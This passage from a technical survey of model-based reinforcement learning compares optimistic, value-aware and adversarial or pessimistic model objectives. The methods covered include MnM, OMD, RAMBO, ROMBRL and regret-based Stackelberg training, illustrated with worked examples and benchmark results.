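Eysenbach and colleagues first tested MnM on a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles. Half of the time, the agent moved at random instead of taking its chosen action. The reward was 10 at the goal and 0.001 everywhere else. MnM learned the task faster than VMBPO and faster than Q-learning with a perfect model of the environment. In MnM's model, the random moves tended to lead towards the goal, so the agent reached it more often in simulation.

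For this test, they calculated MnM's model from the true dynamics and the current value estimates. The result is good evidence that an optimistic model can speed up learning, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn such a model from data. In a related ablation, taking the logarithm of the reward was crucial, while removing the classifier term made little difference and may have helped slightly.

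The penalty mattered much more when the model was coarse. On a larger grid, the model had to make the same predictions for all cells in each three-by-three block, so it couldn't represent obstacles smaller than a block. Near obstacles, it predicted that the agent could sometimes pass through them. The penalty led MnM to find a way around these places. Without it, the agent tried to walk through the wall and never reached the goal. As with actions B and C, the penalty kept the policy from exploiting a mistake that the model couldn't correct.

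A model that makes one goal look easier to reach than it is can still be useful for other goals. Eysenbach and colleagues reused the model from the first grid for three new goals. For two of them, it worked about as well as the true dynamics. The third goal was hard to reach but similar to the original, and Q-learning succeeded on it only with the biased model.

### What the scaled-up version gives up

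The realism penalty in the policy's reward hurt performance on simulated robots. The penalty keeps the policy away from places where the model is wrong, which are the places an exploration bonus would send it. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the policy's reward and also dropped the logarithm, but kept the new objective for the model. They call this version MnM-approx.

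Without the penalty, the guarantee no longer applies. In the one-step example, the policy would value the uncertain action at 1.67. If another action gave a certain reward of 1.6, the policy would still choose the uncertain action, which really earns 1.5. The two players also no longer share an objective, so the order of play can matter again.

Even so, MnM-approx performed well. It did about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better than VMBPO's published results. On four tasks with a robotic claw, where contact between objects makes the dynamics hard to model, it beat MBPO on all four and a model-free method on two. On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates became very large, a likely sign of model exploitation, while those of MnM-approx stayed more accurate. MnM-approx used imagined trajectories of only one step, and longer ones made the results worse. Short trajectories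 limit how far an optimistic error can grow, so they may have reduced the harm from dropping the penalty.

The learned models were optimistic. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the model predicted that the puck would move towards the gripper before the arm touched it. For the HalfCheetah robot, it overestimated the chance of staying upright after a stumble. The real dynamics of both tasks are deterministic. Weighting outcomes by return changes nothing when only one outcome is possible, so in theory the best model should have been exact. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the bias to the networks' limited capacity, which makes the model treat certain outcomes as random.

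A moving puck may help the policy discover that pushing is worthwhile, and real trials can then correct the details. But watching the imagined episodes would mislead a developer about the task. The objective with the penalty would have provided a trustworthy estimate of the real return alongside the biased predictions, while MnM-approx provides no such estimate.

ALM, a later method that extends MnM to compact learned descriptions of the state, avoids this sacrifice by keeping the penalty in the policy's reward. Wei and colleagues report that it did better than two other methods on five control tasks after 200,000 real steps, and that including the penalty was crucial. Its value estimates were consistently too low, as expected from a lower bound.

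### Paying the model in real return

A more direct option is to score the model by the real return of the policy trained in it. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues do this with optimal model design (OMD) in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021). The policy still maximises its imagined return, so the players have different objectives and the order of play matters. The model has to lead, because if the policy moved first, the model could no longer affect the real return and every model would be an equally good reply.

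The first-order approximation is useless here because it drops the implicit term of the leader's gradient. The model's parameters affect the real return only through the policy, so the direct term is zero and the implicit term is the whole gradient.

This payoff only very weakly constrains the model to match the environment. In the safe-or-risky game, any q above 0.5 makes the policy take the risky action and earn 0.8, so predictions of 0.51, 0.8 and 0.99 all score the same. The payoff doesn't reward the model for overstating the policy's return, but it rewards accuracy only as far as needed to rank the two actions correctly.

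The score also jumps at q = 0.5 and is flat everywhere else, which leaves no gradient to follow. OMD therefore uses a softmax policy, which shifts probability gradually towards the action that looks better. This introduces a slight bias. At a temperature of 0.1, the real return is 0.786 at q = 0.8 and 0.798 at q = 1, because exaggerating the difference between the actions makes the policy choose the better one more reliably. Following the gradient would therefore move q past its true value. At OMD's usual temperature of 0.01, the bias almost disappears.

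For larger problems, Nikishin and colleagues replace the real return with the Bellman error, because estimating the return took more samples. The follower is now a critic that fits its values to the model's predictions. The model's score measures how well those values agree with recorded rewards and next states, which ties the predictions more closely to the environment. If the records include the risky action, the error in the safe-or-risky game is lowest at q = 0.8, so an exaggerated q no longer scores as well.

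They also replace the inverse Hessian in the implicit term with the identity matrix, which amounts to anticipating a single gradient step by the critic instead of its full response. Calculating the inverse brought no significant benefit, perhaps because the critic was never close enough to its best response for the exact formula to help.

### Results with small models

OMD is meant for models that can't represent the whole environment. Nikishin and colleagues tested this in CartPole by giving the model's hidden layers between one and twelve units. With very small networks, OMD achieved clearly higher returns than a model fitted by likelihood. In one run with a single unit per layer, it reached 500, the highest possible return, although its model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. The likelihood-based model used its one unit to track the velocity, and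 its policy did much worse.

The OMD models predicted the next state with higher squared error than networks with random weights, yet the policies trained in them do well in the real task. OMD also held up better when the state included between 16 and 512 added irrelevant random numbers, and results on HalfCheetah were similar.

Nikishin and colleagues support these results with an error bound for the critic's values. For a likelihood-based model, the bound contains 1/(1 − γ)², as in the simulation lemma. For OMD it is ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest Bellman error. The difference of a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, can overstate the improvement because ε measures errors in long-run value and can itself grow with the horizon. At this γ, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 100. An ε of 1, or one per cent of that maximum, already gives a bound of 100,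 which is too loose to be informative. OMD's advantage is that it reduces ε directly, whereas maximising likelihood reduces it only indirectly.

OMD's critics tended to overestimate values, so the agent needed a standard correction that trains two critics. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that training the model to raise returns amplifies the overestimation that already comes from always choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

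### Accuracy where it matters

Many models can lead to the same decisions. Under the principle of value equivalence, two models are interchangeable if they give the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. According to Wei and colleagues, enlarging that set rules out more models, until only the true one remains. A designer can therefore choose how much of the environment the model has to get right. MuZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi, follows a similar idea by training its model to predict rewards and values. OMD's requirement is weaker, since its model only has to preserve the values of the best policy.

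Neither principle can help if every available model ranks the actions wrongly. If the model uses a single success rate for actions B and C, it would lead the policy to C even when scored by real return. MnM could correct this error because its classifier has information that the model lacks.

D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, take a more cautious approach. The model's payoff still depends on accuracy, but some transitions count more than others. A transition's weight depends on how early it comes, how likely the current policy is to produce it, and how much the policy's choices up to that point can be changed. The weight doesn't depend on the return, so overstating rewards doesn't raise the model's payoff. The algorithm also limits the damage a poor model can do, because it uses the model only to estimate the value of actions and takes the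 states from recorded trajectories.

They tested the weighted likelihood on a five-by-five grid in which the effect of each move was reversed in the lower half. The model's only input was the action, not the agent's position, so it couldn't predict correctly in both halves. The policy already behaved deterministically in the lower half and had nothing to learn there. Ordinary likelihood still fitted the model partly to that half because the data included many visits to it. The weighted version fitted the model mainly to the upper half and produced better policies with every amount of data tried. It also did better on a minigolf task with two kinds of terrain and on a simulated swimmer, each with ten runs.

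Wei and colleagues describe a follow-up to OMD that combines the two ideas. The agent's performance determines only how much each state feature counts in the prediction loss, and the model then learns by ordinary prediction under that loss. A feature can become unimportant, but training still does not reward inaccurate predictions of the features that count.

### Where recent methods stand

Several recent systems keep the two objectives separate. *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model*, a 2026 robotics paper, reviews methods that train policies inside learned models, from the Dreamer series to recent robot controllers, and notes that their models learn only to predict observations. The paper trains its own model to predict actions as well, but this objective still rewards accuracy. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses returns to train the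 policy and the critic, and trains the model to predict the next observation, using transitions that the policy produced in training tasks. The model's payoff is therefore neutral, although its data depend on the policy.

Optimistic World Models comes closer to a shared objective, since its model is also trained to increase imagined return. The model must still fit recorded data, but Mete and colleagues add no realism term to the policy's reward. As in MnM-approx, the policy is therefore trained as if the model's predictions were accurate.

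## Paying the model to lower the policy's reward

A positive reward weight is risky in offline learning, because no new data can correct a model that overestimates the policy's return. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained offline to raise imagined return can drift away from the true dynamics. They conclude from results in two earlier papers that such training can do worse than fitting the model once and keeping it fixed.

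A negative reward weight α makes the model's payoff adversarial. The payoff then rises when the model fits the data better and also when the policy's imagined return falls.

Suppose again that the risky action has succeeded in six of ten tries and that the policy always takes it. A reward weight of 0.5 raised the estimate from 0.60 to 0.704. With α = −0.5, the model maximises

0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q) − 0.5q.

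Setting the derivative to zero gives q² − 3q + 1.2 = 0, so the estimate falls to 0.475. The safe action has a reward of 0.5, so a policy that must commit to one action now chooses the safe one. If the same ten tries are among 100 records, the estimate falls to 0.110, and if the data contain no tries, it falls to zero. The adversarial payoff therefore keeps the policy away from actions that the data don't cover.

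As with optimism, the effect of a fixed weight does not shrink as the agent collects more data. If the agent had 600 successes in 1,000 tries, and no other records, the estimate would still be 0.475, and the policy would keep avoiding an action that is almost certainly better than playing safe.

### The worst plausible model

An uncertainty set avoids this problem because it shrinks as data accumulate. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes the robust approach to decision processes, which starts from a set of plausible environments and looks for the policy with the best expected return in the worst of them. Classical versions assume that someone specifies the set in advance. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, instead derive it from the dataset. Their set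 U contains every model whose predictions on the recorded states and actions are close, on average, to those of the best-fitting model. The policy then solves the maximin problem

maximise over π [ minimum over P̂ in U of Ĵ(π, P̂) ].

The set doesn't constrain predictions about states and actions missing from the data, so the worst model in the set can predict very bad outcomes there.

With six successes in ten tries, a set that extends one standard error on either side of the estimate of 0.6 runs from 0.445 to 0.755. The worst case is below 0.5, so the policy takes the safe action. With 600 successes in 1,000 tries, the worst case is 0.585, so the policy takes the risky action.

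The guarantee follows from a short argument. Write m(π) for the lowest imagined return of π in the set, let π be the maximin policy, and let π\* be any other policy. Then

J(π\*) − J(π) = [J(π\*) − m(π\*)] + [m(π\*) − m(π)] + [m(π) − J(π)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a better worst case than π. If the set contains the true environment, the last bracket can't be positive either, because π's worst-case return is then at most its true return. So π falls short of π\* by at most J(π\*) − m(π\*), the amount by which the worst model underestimates π\*'s return. If the risky action's true chance of success is 0.7, this bound is 0.7 − 0.445 = 0.255, and the actual shortfall from playing safe is 0.2.

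The bound in the theorem on equilibria between model and policy depends on two errors, overestimating the current policy's return and underestimating the best policy's. Pessimism removes the first error from the bound but makes the second larger. It also gives the developer a guaranteed minimum, because m(π) is at most the real return. A model trained this way fails the incentive test of honesty by design, but its errors are known to be underestimates.

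How large the remaining term can be depends on the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ √C / (1 − γ)² × √(4ε + sampling error).

Here ε is the size of the set, measured as the largest average KL divergence from the best-fitting model. The coverage ratio C is the largest ratio, over all models considered, of a model's average squared error on the states and actions that π\* visits to its average squared error on the data. If π\* visits no state-action pair more than four times as often as the data do, C is at most 4. If π\* relies on an action that the data lack, C can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. The agent can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover, but not necessarily with the best policy overall. This still requires less of the data than Ross and Bagnell's analysis of fitting a model once and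 trusting it, where the data also had to cover the learned policy's states.

Uehara and Sun were the first to prove a guarantee of this kind. Chen and colleagues say two lemmas in the analysis of a related version are incorrect, and give their own proof.

Neither guarantee is of much use for large neural models. The true environment has to be in the set, and for models with Gaussian predictions Chen and colleagues show how large ε must be to ensure this. The required ε grows with the ratio of distinct state-action pairs to records in the data. A robot with continuous states almost never visits the same pair twice, so this ratio stays close to one however much data the agent has. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues simply set ε to 10. The square root in the bound is then at least 6.3, so if C is at least one, the bound exceeds the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), for every discount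 factor. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of the policies trained in the experiments.

### Who commits first when payoffs are opposed

When model and policy share an objective, the best outcome is the same whoever leads. But committing first can be a disadvantage when their payoffs are opposite. Suppose the data are consistent with two possible worlds. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed.

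A policy that commits to a single action is guaranteed only a reward of 0, because the adversary can then pick the world where that action gives 0. If the adversary has to pick the world first, the policy can choose the action that gives a reward of 1. The gap depends on whether the policy can randomise between the actions and whether the set of worlds is convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its members, such as a world where each action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2.

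| | Policy commits first | World fixed first |
|---|---|---|
| **Single action, two worlds** | 0 | 1 |
| **Random actions, two worlds** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Single action, convex set** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Random actions, convex set** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order stops mattering only when the policy can randomise and the set is convex. Then both orders give 0.5.

These conditions rarely hold for neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, point out that the return is neither concave in the policy's parameters nor convex in the adversary's, so the game's value generally depends on which player moves first. They argue that the policy should lead, because in practice developers choose a policy before it meets whatever conditions exist. The same argument applies offline, where the environment may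 be any member of the set.

Even if the two values are equal, the model-as-leader solution can lack the guarantee. In the last row of the table, an adversary that leads picks the world where each action is rewarded half the time. Always taking A is then a best response, with an imagined return of 0.5, but it gets no reward in world two. A policy that leads has to randomise, which gets it 0.5 in either world.

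Some experimental evidence supports letting the policy lead. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) reports that a robot trained as the leader against an adversary was better at surviving both adversarial and strong random disturbances.

Alternating between full best responses can also fail to converge. In the six-in-ten example with α = −0.5, a policy that always takes the risky action drives the estimate down to 0.475. The policy then switches to the safe action. Understating the risky action no longer lowers the imagined return, so the estimate goes back to 0.6. The policy switches back to the risky action, and the cycle repeats.

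### RAMBO

The worst model in a set of neural networks is hard to find, so *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) replaces the set with a negative reward weight, usually α = −0.0003. It trains the model with the same model gradient as optimistic training but reverses the sign, which makes transitions that turn out better than expected less likely. As before, this small weight matters mainly where recorded data is scarce.

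The algorithm first fits an ensemble of models to the data by likelihood alone. It then repeats three steps 2,000 times:

1. Start from recorded states and simulate two or five steps in the current model.
2. Update the policy and its critic 1,000 times, using equal amounts of recorded and simulated data.
3. Update the model 1,000 times, to fit the data and lower the policy's imagined return.

Each player treats the other as fixed during its own updates, so there is no implicit term. Since α is also fixed, the model can leave the uncertainty set, and the guarantee for the maximin problem doesn't carry over exactly.

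Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect in a problem where an action is a number between −1 and 1, but the data only include actions between −0.3 and 0.3. A model fitted by likelihood alone predicted that actions near 1 would lead to the best states, and the policy chose one of them. The adversarial model fitted the data just as well but predicted poor outcomes for all other actions. Its policy chose about 0.3, the best action in the data.

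RAMBO's pessimism also develops gradually. On a similar one-step problem, its value estimates for unseen actions started too high and fell as the model changed. COMBO, which directly lowers value estimates for unfamiliar actions, was pessimistic from the start. This sometimes left its policy stuck on an inferior action, separated from the best one by actions with low value estimates. Over 20 runs, RAMBO earned an average reward of 1.49 and COMBO 1.41, compared with 1.5 for the best action in the data.

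The main tests used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table sums them over 12 MuJoCo datasets, in which simulated robots run or hop, and six AntMaze datasets, in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates mazes.

| | MuJoCo total | AntMaze total |
|---|---|---|
| **RAMBO, best of three settings per dataset** | 826.2 | 67.0 |
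| **RAMBO, settings chosen offline** | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| **RAMBO without adversarial training** | 694.4 | 45.8 |
| **Best competing method** | 773.0 (MOReL) | 378.0 (IQL) |

On MuJoCo, the adversary clearly helped overall, but its effect varied a lot. With five-step simulations on one Hopper dataset, it raised the score from 36.7 to 93.5. On the corresponding dataset for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, it lowered the score from 85.0 to 62.1. One of the three settings, α = 0, turns the adversary off, and it was the best setting for four of the 12 datasets. The total of 826.2 includes those four results and would have been about 41 points lower with the adversary on everywhere.

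Choosing the best setting by real performance also requires running the policies in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. Rigter and colleagues therefore tried a rule that uses only the training run and picks the setting with the lowest and most stable value estimates. The resulting total of 785.5 is still slightly above the best competing method's, but the margin is much smaller.

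On AntMaze, where the robot gets a reward only at the goal, RAMBO did far worse than IQL, which doesn't use a model. The other model-based methods mostly scored zero. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that model-based methods are too aggressive in these mazes and collide with the walls, so RAMBO's poor results may not come from too much caution.

### A leading policy and a constrained model

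Chen and colleagues argue that RAMBO's alternating updates ignore the order of play, since the worst model is a reply to the policy. Their method, ROMBRL, makes the policy the leader and keeps the limit on how badly the model may fit. The model minimises

Ĵ(π, P̂) + λ(K − ε),

where K is its average KL divergence from the best-fitting model on the recorded data. The multiplier λ is the price of a poor fit. It rises when K is above ε and falls when K is below it, so the model should end up inside the set. The model learns fastest, the multiplier more slowly, and the policy slowest of all. The policy's update includes an extra second-order term for how both the model and the multiplier will respond. Approximations keep the cost down, and one epoch took about 13 per cent longer than with RAMBO.

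The experiments tested the trained policies with added noise, whose standard deviation was five per cent of each change in the state. The table compares average scores with those of RAMBO and MOBILE. MOBILE fits its models once and penalises the policy for relying on predictions the models disagree about. The nine datasets exclude those collected by random behaviour.

| | ROMBRL | MOBILE | RAMBO |
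|---|---|---|---|
| **12 datasets, with noise** | 77.7 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| **9 datasets, with noise** | 93.4 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| **9 datasets, no noise** | 92.8 | 95.9 | 82.7 |

ROMBRL scored highest with noise and slightly below MOBILE without it. Chen and colleagues expected this trade-off, since their objective prepares the policy for many environments, not only the one that produced the data. But an adversarial model doesn't guarantee robustness. Adding noise lowered RAMBO's score by 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for MOBILE. Two Walker2D datasets, where RAMBO scored below 20, account for about 60 per cent of the gap between ROMBRL and RAMBO. The results come from few runs (the tables give three seeds per method, while the appendix gives five).

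A second test involved tokamaks, devices that confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The controller had to make three properties of the plasma follow targets. ROMBRL had the lowest error on two of them, and its average error was 47.1. CQL, which doesn't use a model, came second with 68.3. RAMBO's average error was 167.6 and varied greatly between runs. The test environment was a set of neural networks trained on data from a real tokamak, so these results don't show how well the controllers would work on the real device.

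Further tests showed that the method is sensitive to its settings. On one Hopper dataset, the score fell to about 3 when the policy learned as fast as the model. On the same dataset, a small ε worked well with little noise, but stronger noise required an ε of 20 or 50. The uncertainty set has to contain the environment that produced the data, as in the theorem, but here it also has to allow for disturbances that the data never included. Its right size therefore depends on where the policy will run as well as on how many records the agent has.

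### What the extra term can contribute

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the policy's update on a single Walker2D dataset to test the effect of the order of play. Plain alternation gave the lowest return. Anticipating the model's response with a fixed multiplier raised the return only marginally. The full method, which also anticipates changes in the multiplier, gave a much higher return. They conclude that robustness comes largely from anticipating how the boundary of the uncertainty set adjusts.

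The envelope theorem casts doubt on this explanation. The policy affects imagined return Ĵ, but it doesn't affect K, because the dataset is fixed. Suppose the model has reached its exact constrained best response. If it is strictly inside the set, the gradient of Ĵ with respect to the model is zero, and so is the implicit term. If it is on the boundary, where K = ε, the gradients with respect to the model satisfy

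∇Ĵ = −λ∇K.

Now let the policy change slightly, so that the worst model moves by a small amount d. The model stays on the boundary, so K doesn't change and ∇K · d = 0. Therefore

∇Ĵ · d = −λ∇K · d = 0.

The implicit term is again zero if there is a single worst model and it changes smoothly with the policy. The second-order formula in ROMBRL is consistent with this, because for a model that satisfies the gradient equation, the formula's extra term is proportional to λ(K − ε), which is zero on the constraint boundary, where K = ε. The ordinary gradient is therefore enough when the policy leads and the model's constrained reply is exact.

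With a fixed multiplier, the term may not vanish, because the model can accept a worse fit in exchange for a lower return. In the six-in-ten example with α = −0.5, let the policy take the risky action with probability p. The model's estimate falls as p rises. A first-order policy raises p as long as the estimate is above 0.5, so it settles at p = 0.8 with an imagined return of 0.5. An exact leader accounts for the falling estimate and stops at p = 0.4, where the imagined return is 0.52.

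So in theory, anticipation should matter with a fixed multiplier and make no difference with an exact constrained reply. The experimental result was nearly the opposite. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the cancellation, but two explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that the replies were inexact. The model and the multiplier take a limited number of steps per round, and the algorithm estimates the second derivatives from samples. The extra term is then generally not zero, and it may steady the learning. In Garrido-Merchán's zero-sum example, anticipating a single step of the follower was enough to make the distance from the solution shrink instead of grow. Such a benefit would come from the learning process rather than from a better equilibrium.

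The full method also adjusts its multiplier during training, while the other two versions keep it fixed, so some of the gain could come from holding the model to the constraint, whatever gradient the policy uses. To separate this effect from that of the extra term, an experiment would need a fourth version with an adjustable multiplier and an ordinary policy gradient. Giving the model more steps per round would also help, since the advantage of the extra term should shrink as the model's replies to the policy become more exact.

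### When caution goes too far

A maximin policy can give up a lot of return in likely environments to do slightly better in an unlikely one. Rigter names this as a shortcoming of the robust approach and considers two alternatives. A risk-sensitive agent weighs bad outcomes by how likely they are, which requires probabilities and not just a set of possible environments. A minimax-regret agent tries to minimize its largest shortfall from the best possible return in each environment, so an environment where every policy does badly has little effect on its choice of policy.

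Huang and colleagues build regret into a leader-follower game called RRL-Stack. Their adversary changes the conditions in a simulator, so it isn't a model fitted to offline data, but the payoff could apply to either. The adversary maximises

w × (−return of the policy) + (1 − w) × best possible return in that environment.

With w = 1 this is the maximin problem. With w = 0.5 the adversary maximises regret, and with w = 0 it picks the environment that offers the highest return. The table applies this to the set from 0.445 to 0.755, for a policy that leads and can randomise.

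| w | Share of risky action | Return in the adversary's chosen world | Real return if the true chance is 0.445 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **0.5** | just under 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.455 |
| **0** | 1 | 0.755 | 0.445 |

With w = 0.5, the adversary chooses the world where success is likely as long as the policy takes the risky action less than 82 per cent of the time, because refusing a good action causes more regret than accepting a slightly bad one. The policy takes the risky action much more often and loses at most 0.045 compared with playing safe. But the developer can no longer rely on the policy's imagined return as a lower bound on its real return.

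In one experiment, a car had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. With fully opposed payoffs, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane completely, which made the task impossible. The merging car learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With w = 0.5, the merging car learned to enter the middle lane and immediately move to the far one. Unlike a policy trained with no adversary, it coped with a wide range of behaviour from the other car.

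In a second experiment, the policy had to land a spacecraft that responded to its commands after a delay. The policy worked well with w set to 0.4 or 0.5, but it was too cautious at 0.6 and 1 and not robust at 0. The useful range was narrow, although a rule that adjusted w automatically did about as well as the best fixed values. The method also requires training a second policy in each new environment to estimate the best possible return.

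Huang and colleagues also found that including the implicit term made training more stable when w was 0.5. This finding fits the envelope argument better than the ROMBRL result does, because the two players' payoffs are no longer opposite, so the term can matter even when the replies are exact.

Another way to limit caution is to compare the policy with the behaviour that produced the data. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this relative pessimism. The policy leads, and a critic follows by looking for the worst plausible difference between the policy's return and that behaviour's return. *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning* (2023) also has the policy lead, but it uses ordinary pessimism, where the follower picks a low value estimate that is still consistent with the recorded transitions.

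Applying the idea to the safe-or-risky game shows the difference. Suppose the data came from an agent that always took the risky action, with six successes in ten. Ordinary pessimism makes the new policy play safe, so it would earn 0.255 less per round than the old agent if the true chance of success were 0.755. Relative pessimism guards against that possible loss. Copying the old agent can never do worse than the old agent, so the new policy keeps taking the risky action.

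An agent that learns online can combine caution with optimism. Rigter and colleagues describe an earlier method, now known as RH-UCRL, that trains a policy against an adversary. It learns an optimistic model to encourage exploration and a pessimistic one to prepare the policy for disturbances. The method needs estimates of the model's uncertainty and a separate policy for the adversary, neither of which RAMBO uses.

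A method can be cautious without changing the model. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes *MORAL*, in which an ensemble learns from the data by likelihood alone. The ensemble then generates several candidate next states, and an adversary selects one near the pessimistic end for the policy to train on. Selecting a state further down the ranking makes the training more cautious. Cao and colleagues criticise RAMBO for the extra computation its model updates require, and report an average score of 86.3 for *MORAL* over 15 offline tasks. The pessimism enters only through the choice of samples, so the ensemble's payoff stays neutral, as the model's does in *SOMBRL*.
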